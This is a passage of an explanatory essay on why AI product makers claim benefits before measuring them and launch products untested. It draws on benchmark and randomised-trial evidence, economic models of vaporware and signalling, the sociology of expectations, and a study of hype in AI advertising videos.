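# Overclaiming and premature launch in AI products: why value is asserted before it is shown

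## What is claimed for an AI product and what would show it

Companies often claim benefits for their AI products, from hours saved in an office to earlier diagnoses in a hospital, before anyone has measured them. An overclaim is a statement about a product that goes beyond the evidence its maker has at the time of the statement, even if the statement later proves true. A premature launch is the release or sale of a product before anyone has tested its main promised function or benefit in conditions like those in which it will be used.

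A product can be overclaimed or launched prematurely even if its AI is good at its tasks. A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, for example, it reported that the model's work equalled or beat that of professionals on 84.9% of tasks in GDPval, a test OpenAI had built from real work in 44 occupations. A benefit claim is a statement that people or organisations who use a product end up better off, such as in time, money or health. The researchers Jessica Morley and Joe Zhang told a British health-technology conference in March 2026 that AI firms often present benefits as an "automatic consequence of capability" (Digital Health News, *Experts caution against ‘snake oil’ claims in AI research*, 2026).

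Claims about an AI product fall into four levels: that it uses AI, that it performs well on a test, that it helps the person using it, and that it benefits the organisation or society. Proving a claim at one level does not prove the next. In a hypothetical example, a shop employs 50 support agents who each answer 60 customer emails a day and spend six minutes on each email. A software firm offers the shop a tool that drafts the replies.

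### The product uses AI

The most basic claim is that the tool uses AI at all. Someone can settle this by checking what software produces the drafts and how much of the work people do behind the scenes. If the tool only matches keywords to 200 stored templates, the label "AI-powered" is false, although the templates may still be useful.

AI washing means stating or implying that a product uses AI when it does not, or that its AI achieves more than it does. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, sorts the practice into types, including renaming a rules-based workflow "AI-powered" and advertising a service as fully autonomous when it depends on human reviewers. The consumer study *AI-washing* (2025) also applies the term to firms that hide or play down their use of AI, but overstatement is the usual sense and the one relevant to overclaiming.

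### It performs well on a test

Suppose the software firm runs its tool on 1,000 old emails and asks experienced support managers to judge the drafts. They find that 90% are fit to send after light editing and that each of the rest contains a factual error. To support a capability claim like this, the firm should use emails the tool was not trained on, publish the test set-up, and have people with no stake in the result score the drafts. A prospective evaluation, which tests the tool on new emails as they arrive, would provide stronger evidence.

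The software around a model can greatly change its benchmark score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a different adapter. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. The choice of test matters just as much. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of very hard professional work on which the best model scored 12% in November 2026, seven months after GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval. Both scores come from capable models, and a buyer who sees only one of them learns little about how well a model would work on a support desk.

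A test also may not measure what its name suggests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found that more than half either used a contested definition of the ability being tested or did not define it. For slightly under half, the makers gave no argument or data to show that the test measured that ability. Professional exams are a familiar example. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), point out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

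### It helps the person using it

The shop's agents have to send a correct reply, and the tool's 90% score covers only part of that job. An agent must still read the email and look up the order to have something to check the draft against. Checking the draft takes three minutes. Nine drafts in ten then need 40 seconds of editing, and the tenth needs a fresh reply, which takes four minutes, so editing and rewriting add an average of one minute per email.

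| Minutes per email | By hand | With the tool, full check | With the tool, quick skim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email and look up the order | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Check the draft | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Write, edit or rewrite | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Wrong replies sent per 100 emails | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The tool saves no time if the agent fully checks each draft. A much better score would help only a little, because even if no draft needed editing, an agent who kept checking would still spend five minutes per email and so work at most 1.2 times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the general rule that the speedup cannot exceed the time the task takes by hand divided by the time spent instructing the tool, waiting for it and checking its work.

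An agent who skims and presses send saves 3.5 minutes per email and looks far more productive, but sends seven extra wrong replies per hundred. Dividing 3.5 by 0.07 gives 50 minutes per wrong reply, which Lijo calls the break-even defect cost. Skimming saves time overall if a wrong reply takes less than 50 minutes of somebody's time to fix. Otherwise, the agent has only moved the work to a colleague or the customer.

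Users can stop checking a tool's drafts once errors are rare enough. In one of Lijo's worked examples, a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking then stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. High capability can therefore save time, but someone has to measure the error rate first. To be 95% confident that a tool has reached that level, its buyer would need 352 checked drafts in a row without an error.

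The gap between an AI product's test results and its practical benefit can be large, as OpenAI's own figures show. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, OpenAI wrote that leading models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It warned in the next sentence that these figures left out human oversight, repeated attempts and integration into a workplace. Marketing AI Institute repeated the number without the warning in its headline, *OpenAI's New Benchmark Shows AI Does Knowledge Work 100X Faster and Cheaper*.

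Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, the accompanying paper, worked out what happens when an expert reviews the model's output and redoes whatever falls short. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's running time, R the expert's review time, H the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and w the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5, with a w of 39%, was 90 times as fast as an expert on running time alone and 1.12 times as fast once review and redoing counted. GPT-4o, an older model with a w of 12.5%, came out at 0.87, so an expert who tried it first would have lost time. The formula puts the break-even point at a w of about 27%, roughly R divided by H. These are estimates and nobody timed the whole process. They are also somewhat harsh on the models, because the expert in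 the formula redoes even the tasks on which the model merely drew level.

A benefit claim also depends on what the product is compared with. In OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, "2x faster" means faster than with OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Basis, a company that builds AI agents for accounting, did not compare the new model with an accountant working without AI, though the headline reads like a promise to accountants.

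The best evidence for a benefit claim is usually a randomised trial, an experiment in which chance decides who uses the product or which tasks it is used for. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, motivation and workload. If their results then differ by more than luck would explain, the product is the cause. When people choose for themselves whether to use the product, the groups may have differed from the start, so a difference in results may not be due to the product.

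Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran such a trial on a tool very like the invented one (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). For four weeks in early 2024, it gave an AI reply assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Many agents ignored the suggestions most of the time, and Ni and colleagues estimate that actually using the assistant shortened chats by 4.1%. Customer ratings rose slightly. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change overall, but among the best-rated fifth of agents it rose and ratings fell. Agents with lower ratings had tended to use the assistant more, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have misjudged its effect.

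Hospitals have also used AI to draft replies to patients' messages, with similar results. At NYU, clinicians started from the AI draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one, and those replies took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 for replies written from scratch. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that reviewing and editing often cancelled the gain. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital where clinicians used the draft in 58% of cases and wrote faster when they did, but they spent longer reading before acting, and total time stayed about the same. Better drafts may change this. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that tailoring drafts to the individual doctor cut editing by 26%, though the researchers have not yet measured whether this saves time.

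### It pays off for the organisation or society

If a later version of the shop's tool did save half a minute per email, it would save 25 hours a day across 3,000 emails. The shop would gain only if it turned those hours into a benefit worth more than the licence fee, such as a shorter queue or fewer new hires. At 5.5 minutes per email, one extra repeat message from a customer for every eleven emails would use up the whole saving. To support a claim that the tool benefits the business, the shop would need months of figures on costs, waiting times and repeat contacts, and similar figures from comparable desks without the tool. A claim that it benefits society would need still more evidence, because a shop can save money by pushing work onto its customers.

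Medicine has a formal ladder of this kind. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, used six rungs: technical feasibility, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the doctor's diagnosis, effect on treatment, effect on the patient's health, and costs and benefits to society. They looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 AI products on sale in Europe in March 2023. About 66% of the products had at least one paper, and 31% had evidence above diagnostic accuracy. Among 85 products already on the market in 2020, the share with no published evidence fell from 61% to 19% in three years, so evidence for many of them was published only after they went on sale. European regulators require clinical evidence before approval, but the public cannot see it. The count therefore understates the evidence the makers held, and whether a maker overclaimed depends on that evidence.

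### Truth, evidence and timing

Suppose the software firm advertises that its tool "cuts handling time by 30%". If its managers knew that its own pilot had shown no saving, the statement is a lie. Suppose instead that the firm wrote that it expected the next version to reach 30% by spring, gave sound reasons, and then fell short. That was an honest forecast that failed, and it was not an overclaim, because the firm's evidence supported it.

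Suppose the firm never timed anyone, and a university later runs a trial and finds a saving of exactly 30%. The claim was true all along, but the firm had no evidence for it. Suppose instead that the launch version saved nothing, as in the table, and an update a year later brings the saving to 30%. Then the claim was false when buyers first read it and became true afterwards. GDPval contains a real example. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that trying the model first did not save experts time with GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, but did with GPT-5, released in summer 2025.

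The last two claims are both overclaims, though that may seem unfair to a seller who turned out to be right. A claim should be judged by the evidence available when it was made, because that is when buyers have to act. A shop that signs a contract at launch pays for the months in which the tool saves nothing, and it cannot tell which sellers will be proved right. The legal duty of substantiation, which requires an advertiser to hold adequate evidence before making a claim, follows the same logic. Trials are slow, and because AI changes so quickly, a seller who waits for proof may end up describing last year's model. But the seller can still say "we expect", give the grounds, and let the buyer judge the risk.

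The rule also protects sellers. A firm that runs a careful trial, measures a 30% effect and advertises that figure has not overclaimed, even if larger trials later find 10%.

### Overclaiming and premature launch

Overclaiming and premature launch can happen separately, because the first concerns what a seller says and the second concerns what it releases. A firm might test its tool for three months on working support desks, measure a saving of 5%, and advertise 30%, which is an overclaim about a properly tested product. Another firm might release an untested tool with a plain notice that nobody has measured whether it saves time. That launch is premature if saving time is the tool's main purpose, but the firm has not overclaimed. Vaporware, a product that arrives long after its announced date or never, can involve an overclaim without any launch.

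An AI product's popularity is no substitute for testing it. Hossein Estiri wrote in a 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine that "deployment is not validation, adoption is not evidence". For example, thousands of agents may use a drafting tool because their employer switched it on.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why sellers gain by making claims early, but not how often they do it. Adverts, news and research papers show what people promised and how firmly. Randomised trials show what a product caused for the people and tasks in the trial. Records from deployed systems cover far more users, but something other than the product may explain the results. Surveys show what people believe, which can differ from what is measured. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* describes a five-week test of AI-drafted replies to patients in which reply times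 did not change, yet clinicians thought they had saved time. Case reports describe a single launch in detail but cannot show how typical it was. Court and regulator files can reveal what a firm knew when it made a claim, but only in cases that someone chose to pursue. Earlier technology booms give a sense of how long benefits take to arrive.

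## Theory: why sellers announce and launch before they have proof

A seller who claims a benefit before measuring it risks buyers finding out that the claim was wrong. Since the 1980s, economists have tried to work out when that risk is worth taking. Most of their models deal with preannouncements, in which a company describes a product that nobody can buy yet, and many grew out of disputes over IBM and Microsoft. Sociologists have focused more on what happens to a promise once other people start to rely on it.

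### Announcements that make buyers wait

Suppose the shop with 50 support agents is about to buy a drafting tool when a second software firm announces a better one for next spring. Installing either tool takes months, so the shop will buy only once. If its managers believe the announcement, they will wait, and the first firm will lose the sale even though the second firm's product doesn't exist yet.

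Waiting matters more in markets with network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models a market of this kind in which people move to a new product gradually. For a while, the first to move own a product that works with almost nobody else's, so a better technology may fail because no one wants to go first. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. There can also be excess momentum, where newcomers rush to the new product and strand everyone who owns the old one. A preannouncement can determine whether the market moves to the new product, because every buyer who waits is one fewer user of the old product when the new one arrives.

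*Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) models a market in which two customers arrive one after the other and a new product may turn out only slightly better than the old one. If it does, and the first customer has already bought the old product, the second buys it too for compatibility, and the new firm sells nothing. If an announcement has persuaded the first customer to wait, the new firm sells to both.

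In one real case, Circuit City, the leading electronics retailer in the United States, announced DIVX in September 1997. DIVX was a pay-per-view disc that would not play on DVD players, which had gone on sale in the country early that year. Circuit City gave no firm release date and for months had no player to show. DVD sales dipped that autumn. Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, analysed monthly sales and found them generally consistent with the idea that the announcement had briefly slowed DVD's growth. They could not tell whether Circuit City had announced early to hold DVD back or had believed that DIVX was nearly ready. DIVX reached shops about a year after the announcement, and Circuit City abandoned it in June 1999 after investing more than $207 million.

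### Lying to deter a rival

Farrell and Saloner considered only true announcements, which can still do harm because buyers who wait may gain while owners of the old product lose. An early view was that firms would not make false ones. The US Department of Justice had accused IBM of announcing its System/360 computers prematurely to hurt competitors. The economists Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood defended the practice in a 1983 book on the case. They argued that a deliberate falsehood was "highly improbable" because a firm that told one would ruin its own reputation (quoted in Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, *Vaporware*, 2005).

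Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, described conditions in which a false announcement does pay. The audience they had in mind was a rival firm. Their model is a signalling game, in which one side has private information and the other has to infer it from behaviour. In outline it runs as follows:

1. A firm knows how costly its new product will be to develop, and its rival does not.
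2. The firm announces the product.
3. The rival judges from the announcement how strong the firm is, and decides whether to develop a competing product.
4. The truth comes out, and a firm that announced falsely pays a penalty.

Firms with middling development costs are the ones that lie about when their product will be ready. In an invented example, firms with higher costs develop more slowly, and a rival stays out of the market only if it expects the product within three months. Keeping the rival out is worth 20 to the firm, and each month of lateness costs it 2. A firm with very low costs can deliver in three months, so it truthfully promises that. A firm with middling costs needs nine months. If it also promises three, it loses 12 for being six months late but still comes out 8 ahead. A firm with high costs needs two years, so the same promise would cost it 42 to gain 20. The rival can't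 ignore a three-month promise, because some of the firms that make it will keep it.

The result depends on the penalty for lying, and Choi and colleagues object that Bayus, Jain and Rao assumed one without explaining where it comes from. Without it, the high-cost firm would also promise three months, and rivals would soon learn to ignore every firm's promises.

Bayus, Jain and Rao also collected data on 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 47% came out more than three months late. This figure cannot show how many companies lied, because an honest company that misjudges its schedule is late too.

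Surveys of managers give somewhat more direct evidence about motives. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, 2004) reports a survey of senior marketing executives in computer hardware, software and telecommunications, with usable answers about 113 preannounced products. About 70% had come out late, by an average of 9.3 weeks. Delays were longer when the company had made the announcement to pre-empt or answer a competitor, as the deterrence models would suggest. They were also longer for more innovative products and in companies whose departments coordinated badly, and poor coordination had the largest estimated effect. Some of the lateness therefore looks like ordinary disorganisation. The link with competition may also be innocent, since a company that hurries to answer a rival may misjudge the date. Only about one in six of the executives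 replied, and they were describing their own products.

An announcement can also backfire by attracting the rival it was meant to scare off. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) adds uncertainty about whether a market for the new product exists. If an established firm is known to forecast demand well, a rival that hears of its plans may conclude that the market is worth entering. Such a firm does better to keep quiet and let the rival stay pessimistic, unless an announcement would greatly increase its own sales, in which case it announces truthfully. A firm that forecasts poorly reveals little about the market by announcing. If an announcement would also do little to increase demand for its product, its best strategy is to announce plans it may not intend to carry out.

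This implies that in new fields, where everyone forecasts poorly, announcements are least informative about demand and established firms have the most reason to make empty ones.

### Reputation as a check on false claims

Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood argued that reputation would keep firms honest. In two later models that test this argument, reputation restrains only some firms.

*Vaporware* (Levy, 1996) considers a firm whose upgrade will be ready at date 3, 4 or 5. Buyers do not know which, and they will pay extra for the firm's current product just before they expect the upgrade. A firm that will be ready at date 3 always announces that date. A slower firm's announcement depends on how likely buyers initially thought each date was.

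| Buyers' chance for date 3 | Buyers' chance for date 4 | Firm ready at date 4 first announces | Firm ready at date 5 first announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Above 1/3 | Date 3 (false) | Date 3 (false) |
| Above 1/2 | Below 1/3 | Date 4 (true) | Date 3 (false) |
| Below 1/2 | Above 1/3 | Date 4 (true) | Date 4 (false) |
| Below 1/2 | Below 1/3 | Date 4 (true) | Date 5 (true) |

Only the most sceptical buyers (bottom row) hear the truth from every seller. Trusting buyers hear the most lies, because a lie is worth telling only to people who will believe it. Levy compares successful vaporware to a firm "cashing in on its reputation". Here reputation makes lying profitable, which is nearly the reverse of the early argument.

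Choi and colleagues looked at what a liar loses later. In their model a firm brings out two products in succession, and buyers learn the true quality of the first before they decide whether to wait for the second. The firm can call a mediocre product excellent at no immediate cost. It stays honest only if

(profit from the extra buyers an honest firm will attract next time) ≥ (profit from the extra buyers a lie attracts now)

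with next time's profit discounted because it comes later.

Another set of invented figures shows which firms pass this test. Calling a mediocre product excellent makes 1,000 more customers wait for it, and the firm earns 20 from each, or 20,000 in total. If the firm is honest, 400 more customers will wait for its next product than if it had lied. Each will bring in 100 if that product is excellent and 20 if it is mediocre, and the firm counts future money at 90% of its value. A firm with an 80% chance of making an excellent product expects 84 per customer, so honesty is worth 400 × 84 × 0.9 = 30,240. That is more than the 20,000 from lying, so the firm tells the truth. A firm with a 30% chance expects only 44 per customer, so it lies because honesty is worth only 15,840.

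In this model, more innovative firms are more honest because they have more to sell later. Buyers who know this treat a claim of excellence as weak evidence. Choi and colleagues prove that these buyers are better off, on average, than they would be if nobody could make announcements. This result supports allowing announcements, but it assumes that buyers discount claims by the right amount and that there are no network effects.

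The model ends with the firm's second product, and the firm's announcements about that product carry no information because it no longer has a reputation to protect. A start-up that must raise money this year or close is in much the same position.

### Quality that buyers cannot check

Reputation deters broken promises best when failure is easy to see, and a missed deadline is much easier to see than a tool's failure to save time. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 101 firms that missed a product deadline, in which announcing the delay cut a firm's market value by 5.25% on average.

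In the model of Choi and colleagues, everyone learns a product's true quality once it arrives. If buyers instead had only an even chance of learning it, the expected penalty for the more innovative firm in the invented example would fall from 30,240 to at most 15,120. That is less than the 20,000 the firm can earn by lying, so it would lie too.

Economists distinguish two ways in which quality can be hidden. Buyers may be unable to judge it before they pay, as with a used car. They then offer only an average price, so sellers of good cars keep them off the market, and the cars left for sale are the bad ones, or "lemons". The buyer of a lemon eventually finds out, but buyers of some other goods may never do so. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) named these credence goods. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs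 again but not whether it needed the new part.

Many benefit claims for AI products are like this. The shop's agents can see straight away that the drafts are fluent, but not what their day would have been like without the tool. They may feel faster when they are not, as some clinicians did with AI-drafted replies. A buyer who wrongly believes a product works does not complain or warn others, and probably renews the contract. This also hurts honest sellers, because a measured saving of 5% looks poor next to a rival's unmeasured claim of 30%.

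The comparison with car repair has limits, because a driver cannot run the same car with and without the new part, while a large employer can test a tool by giving it to half its staff, as Alibaba did. The cost of checking is what protects the seller. A company with 50 agents may reasonably decide that a trial would cost more than it could save. If a thousand such companies decide the same, nobody checks a product that all of them use.

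### Betas, previews and updates

Software companies have long released unfinished products as "beta" versions for users to try. Many AI companies now announce products in "private preview", which only selected customers can use. The payments company Stripe used the phrase "private preview" 84 times in its blog post announcing 288 products and improvements at its 2026 conference, according to Constellation Research's *The private preview plague* (2026). Constellation Research says companies do this partly to be in the news when a rival holds a conference. It advises buyers to set aside any announcement without an availability date in the next eight weeks. A commentator chose its examples, so they do not show whether previews have become more common.

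A preview can be the test that a careful seller should run. If the drafting firm gives its tool to ten shops, times their agents and makes no claim until it has the results, it has neither overclaimed nor launched prematurely. It overclaims if it advertises the saving on the day the preview opens, before it has measured any.

Labels like these make early release easier, because users forgive faults in a beta that they would not forgive in a finished product. Similarly, Levy suggested that if everyone knew release dates were uncertain, buyers might be more forgiving of delays, and slow firms might be more inclined to make false announcements.

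Updates further reduce the risk of launching early. A carmaker that sells a faulty part has to recall it, while a software firm can replace a faulty version for every customer overnight. This helps buyers, who may get a working product sooner. But it also makes the seller harder to hold to account, since after a shop has spent three months measuring the spring version, the seller may say that the summer version has fixed the problem.

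### Launching now or testing first

The sellers in the models of Levy and of Choi and colleagues know the truth and choose whether to tell it. A company with a new AI product often does not know whether the product helps anyone, and has to decide whether to find out before the launch.

This example uses invented figures to show what determines whether a company should test a product before launching it. The product has a 0.5 probability of working, and a working product is worth 100 to the company. A test would reveal whether it works, but would cost 5 and take long enough for a rival to capture 40% of that value. If the company launches without a test and the product does not work, there is a 0.3 probability that buyers find out, in which case the company loses 60 in refunds and lost trust. If they do not find out, the company earns 10.

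Launching now is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × (−60) + 0.7 × 10) = 44.5

A company that tests first sells the product only if it works, and then gets 60 instead of 100:

0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25

So the company launches. But if the rival captures only 10%, buyers discover a dud with probability 0.9, and discovery costs the company 100, then launching is worth 5.5 and testing 40, so the company tests instead. The table also shows the effect of each change alone.

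| Figures used | Launch now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 44.5 | 25.0 |
| Rival captures 10% instead of 40% | 44.5 | 40.0 |
| Discovery costs 100 instead of 60 | 38.5 | 25.0 |
| Buyers discover a dud with probability 0.9 instead of 0.3 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| All three changes | 5.5 | 40.0 |
| All three, but a "preview" label cuts the cost of discovery to 20 | 41.5 | 40.0 |

With these figures, better detection is the only change that makes testing worthwhile on its own, and only barely. The company prefers to launch untested unless buyers would discover a dud at least 86% of the time. Larger penalties help little while most duds go unnoticed. As the last row shows, a label that softens buyers' reactions can undo the effect of all three changes.

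A company can launch before it has proof without being dishonest or even optimistic. With the starting figures, launching beats testing for any product with more than about a 12% chance of working. The company's calculation also leaves out buyers' losses. In 35% of launches, buyers pay for a product that doesn't work and never find out.

Competition can deter companies from testing even when they would otherwise prefer it. If all its rivals tested their products too, so that the company lost no sales by waiting, testing would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45, slightly more than the 44.5 from launching. Each company would therefore be willing to test if it could count on the others to do the same. A rule requiring all of them to test might cost them little, though it would still delay the products that work.

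The example deliberately ignores testing errors and the option of launching to a few customers while testing. Different figures would also give different answers, and nobody has published such figures for actual AI products. For a medical device, where a regulator demands evidence and a failure may injure someone, the chance of detection and the resulting loss could both be high enough to make testing the obvious choice.

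### How a promise becomes a requirement

In the sociology of expectations, which studies how beliefs about the future shape technology, a promise keeps affecting people after its maker has moved on, whereas in the economic models it ends once the product arrives. In 1993 Harro van Lente described this process as a cycle that begins when someone makes a broad promise about a technology. Funders, users and regulators take an interest and turn the promise into specific requirements. Developers then have to meet those requirements, and everyone judges progress by them. If the results fall short, people adjust the promise or explain the gap away, and the cycle starts again.

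At the shop, overclaiming might begin with a keynote speech about AI transforming customer service. The shop's head office hears it and plans for each agent to answer 20% more emails next year. The support manager then asks software firms for a tool that can deliver that increase. A firm that offers the 5% it measured in its pilot does not meet the requirement, so the winning firm promises 20%. The shop cuts its staff budget before anyone can measure the saving. Nobody had to lie knowingly for this to happen, and several people now have a reason not to check the claim closely.

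Borup and colleagues argued in a 2006 survey of the field that expectations routinely attract investment, give people roles and guide what they do next. On this view, a promise is more than a forecast, because it changes how people act before anyone knows whether it will come true.

In their 2026 book *After Hype*, the Edinburgh researchers Pollock and Williams describe hype as an organised business. They argue that during the dotcom boom, entrepreneurs and journalists inflated expectations and nobody held them to account. Since then, analyst firms such as Gartner, known for its "hype cycle" chart, have sorted technologies into categories and ranked the companies in them, and those rankings influence where investors and customers put their money. When generative AI drew extraordinary claims in 2024, analysts split the field within months into areas such as autonomous coding, each with its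 own expected path to adoption.

Pollock and Williams give Juvo as an example of a firm that learned the rules. Juvo wanted to give people with little access to banking a digital financial identity, but its first pitch failed to interest the market's gatekeepers. It then described its business as "financial identity as a service", to fit the way analysts classify companies, and won their endorsement and a partnership with Mastercard. Pollock and Williams credit the turnaround to the better-fitting story. One success cannot show how often a new story is enough, since firms that tried the same thing and failed are less likely to be recorded. But the case suggests that the first audience for a claim may be an analyst who will never use the product, which is a motive for overclaiming that the economic models leave out.

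### The defence of hype

Some scholars think inflated promises do more good than harm. Nobody can show what a radically new technology is worth until someone has paid to build it, and its first users need time to learn what it is good for. Some products become worthwhile only when many people use them and other companies make compatible products. A shared and somewhat exaggerated vision can attract money and get everyone to prepare for the same future. In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman made a related argument, about a "hiding hand". He argued that people who underestimate how hard a project will be take on work they would otherwise have refused, then find ways round the difficulties because they are already committed.

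This is a good argument for making promises early, but a weaker one for making promises that go beyond the evidence. For example, hardware makers and film studios published a common DVD specification in September 1996, and several studios committed to releasing films before anyone could buy a player. This coordination worked, but each company could check in the specification what it was committing to. Circuit City's announcement of DIVX also won commitments from studios, although the company had no date and no player to show. The announcement slowed other people's plans for a while, and then DIVX failed.

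People who plan around a false promise also bear its costs, and they lose more the more they have prepared. Wu and colleagues describe software developers who had to stretch their budgets for six to 18 months, or drop projects, because an operating system was late. DigiNet, a company that resold Sun Microsystems' products, closed partly because Sun's Java programming language did not deliver what was promised in time.

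The funding argument is harder to dismiss, because exaggeration may draw money into a field that would otherwise get too little, and some of that money will pay for products that work. Customers of early AI products that saved them no time may well have helped to pay for the better ones that followed. Society could gain even if those customers lost, but they were acting as investors without knowing it and without a share in the returns. Exaggeration also affects which projects get the money. If all sellers inflate their claims, funders have no good way to pick out the best project, which is the lemons problem again.

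The claim that society needs overclaiming to innovate is plausible but untested. A list of hyped technologies that succeeded is not enough to support it, because a list of hyped technologies that failed would be just as easy to make. A fair test would compare projects that looked equally promising at the start but whose backers exaggerated to different degrees, and would also count the projects that lost funding to those projects.

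### Predictions still untested for AI

If companies announce early to hold back rivals, their least reliable announcements should cluster around rivals' launches. The survey by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this for an earlier generation of hardware and software. Constellation Research describes similar timing at AI conferences, but its cases are hand-picked. A researcher could test the idea by recording what every large AI company promised over two years, and by when, then checking whether promises made in the week of a rival's event were less reliable than the rest.

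The models differ on which companies buyers should distrust. In Levy's model, a trusted firm gains the most from a lie, whereas in Choi and colleagues' model, the most capable firm has the most to lose. The older data slightly favour Choi and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found shorter delays at firms that dominated their markets, although the result was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.084), and they report that Bayus, Jain and Rao found fewer long delays at larger firms. Fear of antitrust action could explain both findings equally well. The leading AI companies are both widely trusted and highly capable, so the models don't clearly predict how they will behave.

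If sellers overclaim more when quality is hard to check, overclaims should be rarer for test scores that outsiders can reproduce than for savings inside a customer's business. They should also become less common wherever buyers get a cheap way to measure results. This prediction is still untested for AI products, and it may be the most useful one to test, because buyers and regulators can change how easily results are checked.

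The promise-requirement cycle is the hardest to test. It implies that launch-day promises will reappear as budgets and staffing targets, and that managers will defend those targets after the results disappoint. But a researcher who starts from a target can nearly always find an earlier promise that resembles it. A convincing study would have to start from the promises, including the many that no one took up, and track what happened to them.

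## Studies of launch language in adverts, news and research papers

If sellers exaggerate more when buyers can't easily check, the exaggeration should be visible in what they publish. Researchers look for it by coding adverts, news articles or research papers, which means sorting each passage into categories by agreed rules. Coding shows how common a kind of statement is, but seldom whether an advert overclaims, because adverts rarely include the maker's evidence. Research papers are easier to judge because they have to present their claims and results together.

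### Company videos

Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026), in *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, analysed 53 YouTube videos from August 2022 to July 2024 that promoted generative-AI products to designers and other creative workers. They chose 29 products, including chatbots, image generators and coding tools, from large firms and start-ups. For these products, they picked widely viewed launch videos, trailers and introductions, mostly from the companies' own channels, and left out tutorials and influencers' adverts.

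Zhu divided the videos into 248 segments, drew up a list of codes from 20 of the videos, and applied a revised list to the rest. The team then discussed whether each code counted as hype or responsible communication, decided on a label for each, and grouped the hype codes into six patterns.

| Pattern | Videos (of 53) | What companies do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystify AI | 50 | Hide how the product works, inflate its performance or leave out its risks | Showing an input and a finished result with the steps between hidden; calling functions "magic video" and "magic design" |
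| Democratise AI | 23 | Promise that anyone can use it and that it frees people from dull work | Offering a tool to "the rest of us" |
| Prophesy AI | 16 | Sell a future version or a new era | Presenting an unfinished beta as "just a beginning" |
| Anthropomorphise AI | 15 | Give the product human traits | Calling it a "copilot", "muse" or "companion" |
| AI washing | 11 | Overstate what AI adds to the product | Likening a lesser-known product to ChatGPT |
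| Fearmongering | 8 | Suggest that people without the product will fall behind | Calling it a "last-minute lifesaver" |

Zhu and colleagues reached the figure of 50 out of 53 by counting a video as mystifying if it failed to mention risks or legal compliance, as most did. The figure doesn't mean that 50 companies called their products magic. Adverts for ordinary software probably leave out most risks too, but the team didn't code any for comparison, so the study can't show that AI companies exaggerate more than others. The team also used "AI washing" loosely, to include skewed comparisons and the suggestion that AI can solve any problem.

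Many of the collected phrases are too vague to be overclaims. A company that says its tool makes users "10x more efficient" is making a benefit claim, and a buyer can ask for the measurements. But a promise of "sites beyond imagination" can't be tested, and a buyer can't tell from "magic design" how well the function works. Such language raises expectations without committing the company to anything. Small print can have a similar effect. One advert had "the best Windows ever" in large type, with a faint line stating that the screens were simulated and that features might vary.

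The team also found four better patterns, often in the same videos as the hype:

- Disclosing technical details (17 videos), for example by showing the tool at work in a real workspace.
- Making the product easy to understand (18 videos), for example by stating that a model creates clips of up to 60 seconds.
- Presenting authentic results (17 videos), for example by labelling a clip as generated "without modification".
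- Focusing on functions (11 videos), for example by listing the code editors a tool works with.

Only four videos included a statement that the output was unmodified. An unmodified clip may still be the best of a hundred attempts, so Zhu and colleagues recommend labels such as "sequence shortened" and "selected from 3 tries". These would make demonstrations of capability more honest, but a company could follow all four patterns without measuring whether its product helps anyone.

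The counts also depend on the team's judgement of tone. The team settled disagreements by discussion, which is a weaker check than having two people code the same videos separately and comparing the results. Because the team favoured popular English-language videos, its sample represents prominent campaigns better than AI advertising in general.

### What launch words leave open

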